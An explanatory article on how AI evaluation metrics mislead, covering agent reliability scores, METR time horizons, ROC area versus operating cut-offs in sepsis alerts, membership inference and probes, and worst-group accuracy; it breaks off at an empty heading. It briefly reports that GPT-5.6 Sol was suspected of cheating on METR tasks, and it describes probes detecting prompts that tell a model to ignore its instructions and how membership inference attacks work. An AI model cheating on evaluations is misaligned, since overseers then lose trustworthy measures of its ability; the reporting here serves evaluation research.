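The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three groups. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved considerably but the reliability score rose only a little. The leading companies' models had similar scores. On complex tasks, higher accuracy did not guarantee higher reliability.

The finding is plausible, but some of it may come from the formulas. The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)², so it drops from 0.64 to 0 when a model's success rate rises from 10% to 50% on every task. Successive models could therefore look less reliable for a while as they improve from poor to good, even though each new release would be better for users.

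A similar objection applies to predictability. Its contribution to the overall score is one minus the mean squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task and always states 50% confidence gets 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task and always states 90% gets 0.91. Each agent's confidence matches its success rate, so the difference in score reflects accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep out of their metrics.

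The robustness metrics are ratios, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% after a rewording gets the same 0.8 as one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 16%. The safety score is itself an average, calculated by multiplying the probability of a violation by its mean severity and subtracting the result from one. A severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one. An agent with severe violations on 1% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as an agent with minor violations on 4%, although most employers would prefer one to the other.

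Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own application instead of relying on the total. They also accept that some metrics don't suit every job. For example, taking the same steps each time helps an auditor but may be undesirable in creative work.

### Time horizons

Long tasks resemble repeated ones, because each step is another chance to fail. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, summarizes how well models cope with length in a single number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

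1. Skilled professionals do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an estimate if no reliable times exist.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length.
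4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

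The estimates have become very uncertain as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours. Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by the writer Ethan Mollick.

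In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated suspected cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, as R&D World reported. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

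METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original set and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. All the horizons above come from the original set, in which a program can check every answer.

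### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

A 50% success rate is too low for most delegated work, so users would like to convert the 50% horizon into an 80% or 99% horizon. The conversion depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed so far, with minutes counted in human working time. If the hazard is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon times ln(p)/ln(0.5).

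METR models the success rate on a task of length t with a log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Take a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could support, and a slope of 0.8 for the log-logistic curve:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
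|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 10 seconds |

The task lengths given by the two curves differ by a factor of less than two at 80% success but more than four at 99%. Beyond 16 hours, the log-logistic curve predicts the higher success rate, falling to 20% at 91 hours, compared with 37 hours for a constant hazard. Ord found that both curves fitted METR's 2025 data about equally well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. A constant hazard predicts about a third, which was within the margin of error.

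More data near the 50% mark won't be enough to measure the 99% horizon. METR estimates in its January note that measuring it directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, while the entire older set has 228. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If 2% of the tasks in every band were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

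Even the 80% horizon depends on results from tasks where the agent's success rate is far from 80%. In an analysis for METR (March 2026), Alexander Barry changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the agent's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The log-logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve slope gently. A gentler curve drops below 80% at shorter task lengths and stays above 50% until longer ones. With other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

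Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When he left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed a few research tasks on which the model had done very well.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. So the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon, but a firm deciding whether to give a model a four-hour job today needs to know that model's horizon.

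### Changing risk or mixed difficulty?

Later fits to METR's data suggested that success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord then abandoned the constant hazard and concluded that an agent's hazard probably declines during a task. If so, an agent that has survived the first few hours of a project would be less likely to fail in the next few. Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

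In a hypothetical set of tasks, half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

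Almost all the successes at 8 hours come from easy tasks, so an analyst who looked only at the averages would wrongly think that the agent becomes steadier as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Statisticians call the hidden difference in difficulty "frailty", a term from the study of human mortality, where the frail die early and leave a hardier group behind.

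Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, provided that the hazards differ between tasks in the right way. It could also come from hazards that rise during each task, if the differences between tasks are larger, or from some kinds of falling hazard. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which was true of 19 of the 20 models that Zhao could analyse in METR's later data release. Running more tasks once each would measure the curve more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

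Repeated runs supply the missing information. If the runs of a task nearly always agree, most of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. Such differences flatten the average curve, so the curve for an individual task must be steeper than the average one. Zhao's model makes this exact by letting the total hazard within a task grow as a power of its length. A power below 1 means a falling hazard, 1 a constant hazard and above 1 a rising hazard. Take the log-logistic curve with slope 0.8 and a task at the 50% horizon:

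| Hazard during the task | Power | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

The last column is pass^2 for tasks of that length. An evaluator who runs each task once sees the same 50% in all three cases. By running many tasks twice each, the evaluator can distinguish the cases, although telling 33% from 36% would take a great many tasks.

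METR's repeated runs of the same task often have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two runs in a row would both succeed about 42% of the time across all these tasks, compared with 25% if every task were a coin toss. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that length would be a little under 7 hours. With a constant hazard and equally difficult tasks, it would be 4 hours.

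When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, no valid analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten leading models in the later release, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, it no longer did so for any of the ten.

### When longer tasks make the same steps harder

Zhao's method also relies on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao couldn't check this with METR's data, because each task has only one length, and so built a task that can have any length, a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical in both versions.

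The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In another experiment with the same model, among runs that were correct through step 18, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% at the end of a short task and 13.4% in the middle of a long one. The loss was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

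Most of the loss on the first model, and about half on the second, came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A longer assignment made the model worse at work it could already do, which is a different effect from errors accumulating over more steps.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rates returned to those of a short task. This suggests that users can reduce errors in a long job by splitting it and checking the result at each break, if a reliable check exists.

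The experiment shows that the assumption can fail, but it used two small models on artificial arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that write software. An apparent rise in the hazard during METR's tasks could instead mean that longer tasks are harder from the start. Evaluators could test this by using tasks that begin the same way but differ in length, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

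### Length as a measure of difficulty

Estimating time horizons also involves assuming that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the models. In a second version, they also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For this they used item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

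Task difficulty rose steadily with the time humans took over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Both new versions predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes current estimates.

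This matters more for predicting future progress. The older tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond that. If it leveled off again, say between a week and a month, a modest improvement in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same result. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the standard curve predicts from task length, about 60% of the sets of runs would have matching results. In fact, 83% did, which suggests that task length leaves out much of what determines whether a model succeeds.

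This missing information has a large effect on the 80% horizon. When Jonas Moss (2026), whose analysis Zhao summarizes, gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length, the 80% horizon moved by about a factor of ten. The horizon moved because it depends on which success curve is used. The curve for tasks of typical difficulty for their length can be steep, while the curve averaged over all tasks of each length is shallower because some short tasks are very hard and some long ones are easy.

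Suppose both curves cross 50% at 16 hours, with log-logistic slopes of 3 for typical tasks and 0.5 for tasks drawn at random. The same model then has an 80% horizon of about 10 hours for typical tasks but 1 hour for tasks drawn at random. A firm that sends every incoming job to the model should plan with the 1-hour figure. If staff can recognize the unusually hard jobs and keep them back, the firm could safely delegate much longer ones, and how much longer depends on how well the staff do this.

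## Classifiers that act at one cut-off

Companies often sort cases with a classifier, a program that gives each case a score and acts when the score passes a cut-off set in the program. For example, a chatbot refuses a request, or a hospital computer alerts a nurse. Evaluators often judge the scores as a whole, but users experience only the results at the cut-off in use.

Two rates describe how well a filter flags harmful requests to a chatbot. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful requests it flags. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the filter's cut-off catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms. The operating point is the cut-off in use, together with its two rates.

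### What the ROC area averages

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. Evaluators often summarize it by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It also equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each.

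Most of those false-alarm rates are too high to use. A busy chatbot can't refuse half of its harmless requests, yet false-alarm rates above 50% account for at least half of the area, because the curve never falls. If the company can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, only the first thousandth of the chart matters. Raising the detection rate there from zero to 100% would add at most 0.001 to the area.

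Two filters can therefore have the same area but suit very different uses. Filters C and D, for example, both have an area of 0.75. Filter C gives half of the harmful requests a higher score than any harmless one, and gives the other half the same spread of scores as harmless requests. Its curve starts halfway up the left side of the chart and runs straight to the top right corner. Filter D spreads harmless requests evenly over the whole scale and harmful ones evenly over the top half. Its curve starts at the bottom left, reaches the top halfway across and then stays flat.

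| False-alarm rate | Filter C detects | Filter D detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, filter C catches 250 times as many harmful requests as filter D. Filter D would be better as the first stage of a careful review, since it can clear half of the harmless requests without missing any harmful ones.

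### When harmful cases are rare

The area also leaves out the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags are therefore correct.

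The share of flags that are right is the precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Detecting every harmful case would raise the precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise precision to 49%. When harmful cases are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how the classifier performs at the far left of the ROC curve, where false-alarm rates are lowest.

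Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The filter classifies 99.0% of all requests correctly, whereas a filter that never flags anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, has supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores patients' sepsis risk every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an ROC area of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 in this test. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, a figure that *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*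 also cites.

Much of the disagreement about the area under the curve came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognizing cases that doctors have already noticed.

The second version has a much better area under the curve, so it is a better test of whether a good area means good alerts. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. For each system, they chose the cut-off that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

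| Health system | ROC area | False-alarm rate | Encounters with sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the largest area under the curve, but its alerts were less reliable than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and the two error rates stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right.

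The cut-off that detected 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore end up at a very different operating point. (A single cut-off can also produce different error rates for different groups of patients.)

The area did rank the two versions of the model correctly. The second version beat the first at every site and cut-off, and the share of alerts that were correct rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

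These figures treat each hospital visit as one case, but a nurse sees separate alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared both ways of counting on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommended for initial evaluation. When they counted by hospitalization, the area under the curve was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. When they checked the scores every hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area dropped to 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

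One reason for the gap is that the usual method takes a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues used a version that Epic had not tuned to local patients, which may have made the drop larger. At the four health systems that had tuned theirs, Wong and colleagues found areas of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each score by what happened in the next 12 hours. Even there, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

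### Choosing a cut-off from the costs of errors

Whether it is acceptable for only 26% of alerts to be right depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit accounts for this harm using the threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Among five men with exactly that risk, on average one has cancer and four don't. If he is indifferent between having the biopsy and not having it at that risk, he must consider one missed cancer as bad as four unnecessary biopsies.

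With n patients in total, the formula is:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

In Oregon, 1,000 encounters would include about 64 cases of sepsis. The alerts would catch 38 of them and raise about 110 false alarms. The table compares these alerts with checking everyone and checking nobody. Each entry is the net benefit per 1,000 encounters, where one unit is the benefit of detecting one case.

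| Lowest risk worth checking | Follow the alerts | Check everyone | Check nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | 45 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | −40 | 0 |
| 30% | −9 | −337 | 0 |

If a 2% risk is enough to justify a check, the hospital should check everyone. If a check is justified only when the risk is at least 30%, the hospital should ignore these alerts. In general, if t is the lowest risk that justifies a check, following the alerts is better than checking nobody when their precision is above t, and better than checking everyone when the risk among patients without an alert is below t. The Oregon alerts are therefore useful for any t between about 3% and 26%, and the Michigan alerts only between about 2% and 13%.

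The calculation assumes that every detected case is worth the same. That is doubtful for sepsis, because an alert adds little if it comes just before the diagnosis or if a doctor already suspects the disease. How alerts are counted also matters, because someone who would check a patient at a 10% risk should not respond to every repeated alert if only 4% of them are right.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, with the cut-off changing to match t. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a model for clinical use if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. The method needs scores that are probabilities. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages, so a hospital would first have to measure how often sepsis follows each score.

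Decision curves can help when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the larger area gave somewhat inaccurate probabilities, so neither the area nor the accuracy of the probabilities could settle which model to use. Comparing the models' net benefit at the risk where a patient would choose a biopsy accounts for both.

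### Privacy attacks at very low false-alarm rates

Some uses require far fewer false alarms than a hospital can tolerate. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with HIV, an attacker who confidently and correctly identified a patient's record as part of that data would learn the patient's diagnosis.

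*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that accuracy and ROC area are the wrong ways to judge these attacks. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy and the second is practically useless.

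Their experiments showed a milder version of this contrast. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and kept another 25,000 for comparison. A simple existing attack guesses that a photograph was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. The attack was about 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of photographs with the lowest error. Its overall accuracy came from recognizing photographs that were not in the training data.

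Carlini and colleagues compared eight earlier attacks. The simple one was 59.4% accurate but detected 0.0% of the training photographs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Another was only 53.5% accurate but detected 2.2% at the same rate, because it made confident guesses only about unusual photographs. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, trains many similar models with and without a given record, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles more. LiRA detected 8.4% and was also the most accurate on these photographs, at 63.8%, so the two measures don't always conflict.

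They recommended reporting the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) follows this advice, comparing attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) does the same, and also measures how many examples outside the training set an attack can rule out while missing almost none of those inside it. This second measure is useful when a miss is worse than a false alarm, as when a copyright owner is looking for every copied work in a training set.

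Even with a low false-alarm rate, an attack's accusations can be unreliable if members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) raise this objection to the standard in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. One attack they reviewed detected 7.3% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Its precision was 98.65% when half of the records were members but 89% when a tenth were. They counted an attack as reliable if its precision was at least 95% when a tenth of the records were members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset qualified, though some of the others lacked the figures needed to decide.

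Carlini and colleagues left out the base rate because it is often unknown. That is a good reason to publish the two error rates, which readers can use to calculate the precision for any base rate they think plausible. But it doesn't justify treating a positive result as near-certain.

An attacker also has to choose a cut-off without knowing which records were in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) set LiRA's cut-offs using only models the attacker had trained. The actual false-alarm rates then differed from their targets, and precision often dropped well below its earlier near-perfect level.

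### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Developers face a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe to recognize malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets and one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a simple linear probe had an area under the curve of 0.998 and detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

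They then trained each probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. Calculating the area requires both malicious and harmless prompts, which only seven of the datasets had. They calculated accuracy for all 29, using a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

| Probe | Mean area, 7 datasets | Accuracy at the fixed cut-off, 29 datasets | Detection at 1% false alarms, 7 datasets |
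|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.814 | 77.5% | 38.9% |
| Mean linear | 0.863 | 80.0% | 44.3% |
| MLP | 0.844 | 79.8% | 40.6% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 81.0% | 46.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 82.1% | 44.3% |

The attention probe had the best area under the curve, but MultiMax was the most accurate at the fixed cut-off. This reversal alone is weak evidence, because the difference in accuracy is small and the two measures were calculated on different datasets.

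The results for single datasets are more worrying. On one set of 2,500 harmless conversations about using software tools, every probe flagged at least 97% of them. On another harmless set, the linear probe flagged 93% and the attention probe 0.5%. A probe can fail like this even if it ranks the prompts within a dataset correctly. The ROC area depends only on that ranking, so if every score in a new dataset rises by 0.4, the area stays the same, but many harmless prompts now score above the cut-off.

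The last column allows for such shifts, because David and colleagues reset the cut-off for each dataset to keep false alarms at 1%. A developer would need labelled examples from the new source to do this. Even with the cut-off reset, the detection rate was only 46.3% where the area was 0.918. The linear probe averaged 38.9%, but its results ranged from 0.5% on one dataset to 93.5% on another.

Yet ranking the probes by area gives almost the same order as the last column. The area was a good guide to which probe was best at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it was little help in predicting how much any of them would catch.

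### When nobody knows the cut-off yet

Researchers often have to compare classifiers before anyone has decided how to use them, and different users may want different cut-offs. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends the area because it takes every cut-off into account and so doesn't depend on any one choice. This argument is good when one curve lies above the other throughout, as with the two versions of the sepsis model, because the classifier with the larger area is then better however a user weighs false alarms against missed cases. When the curves cross, the classifier with the larger area may be worse for a particular user. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) considers twelve standard interpretations of the area and concludes that none fits very well.

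The area also has a statistical advantage because it uses every case in the test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a test with 25,000 harmless cases produces 25 false alarms, and a test with 1,000 produces one. The detection rate at that cut-off can therefore depend on a handful of unusual cases.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used LiRA against language models with up to a billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 models and found areas under the ROC curve below 0.7 under typical training conditions. They made the area their main measure because it was easier to present than detection rates across a wide range of false-alarm rates. They also reported those detection rates, but noted that when few records are detected, a few more or fewer crossing the cut-off can change the rate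 greatly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues likewise found that the records LiRA flagged at extremely low false-alarm rates varied greatly between training runs, while its ranking of records was more stable.

A developer who doesn't know the exact cut-off usually has some idea of the acceptable range, and can average performance over it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows how to do this for net benefit, using a limited range of threshold probabilities. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes another privacy attack, reports the partial area, which is the part of the area under the ROC curve at low false-alarm rates. It reports this alongside the detection rate at a single point because the partial area is more stable. Over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, filter C detects 50% of harmful requests on average and filter D detects 1%, although their full areas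 are equal.

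## Groups that the average hides

An accuracy score is also an average over groups of cases, such as patients of different ages or questions in different languages. Suppose a test contains m groups. If group g makes up a share w_g of the test, and the model is right on a fraction a_g of its cases, then:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_m a_m

If a model that is right 95% of the time in every group starts failing every case in a group that makes up 2% of the test, its accuracy falls from 95% to 93.1%. No group can lower the score by more than its share of the test, which here is two points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so a complete failure on 20 questions is hard to notice. A group missing from the test can't affect the score at all.

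Worst-group accuracy is the smallest a_g. If the model's accuracy within each group stays the same in use, its average accuracy will be at least this high for any mix of these groups.

### Misleading cues

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied three tasks in which a misleading cue usually points to the right answer. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, the model has to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear over water. In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

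| Task | Smallest group in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 water birds on land, out of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 pairs with a negative word where one sentence follows from the other, out of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

After ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss (a measure of error), accuracy on new CelebA photographs of blond men is 41%. Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs, so raising that figure to 100% would add only half a percentage point to the average accuracy. Getting them right therefore does very little to reduce the average loss.

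### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, the objective is:

minimize over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Each round has three steps, which Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, also use in an extension of the method:

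1. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g × L_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, the first round moves the weights to 47.5% and 52.5%. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would reach 27% and 73% after ten rounds. A group on which the model keeps failing therefore ends up with most of the weight in training.

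With standard settings, this helped little. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and barely moved on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit even the smallest groups in their training data almost perfectly. Because every group's training loss was close to zero and the failures appeared only on new cases, the algorithm had no high-loss group to prioritize.

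Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalized large parameters much more heavily than usual or stopped training early. A model trained this way has to get some training cases wrong, and which ones it gets wrong depends on whether it was trained with group DRO or ordinary training. With early stopping on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO.

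The fairest comparison is between tuned versions of each method, including a simpler remedy called upweighting, which samples every group equally often during training.

| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
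| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Anyone who chose by average accuracy would therefore have picked the model trained without it in each comparison.

### What later comparisons found

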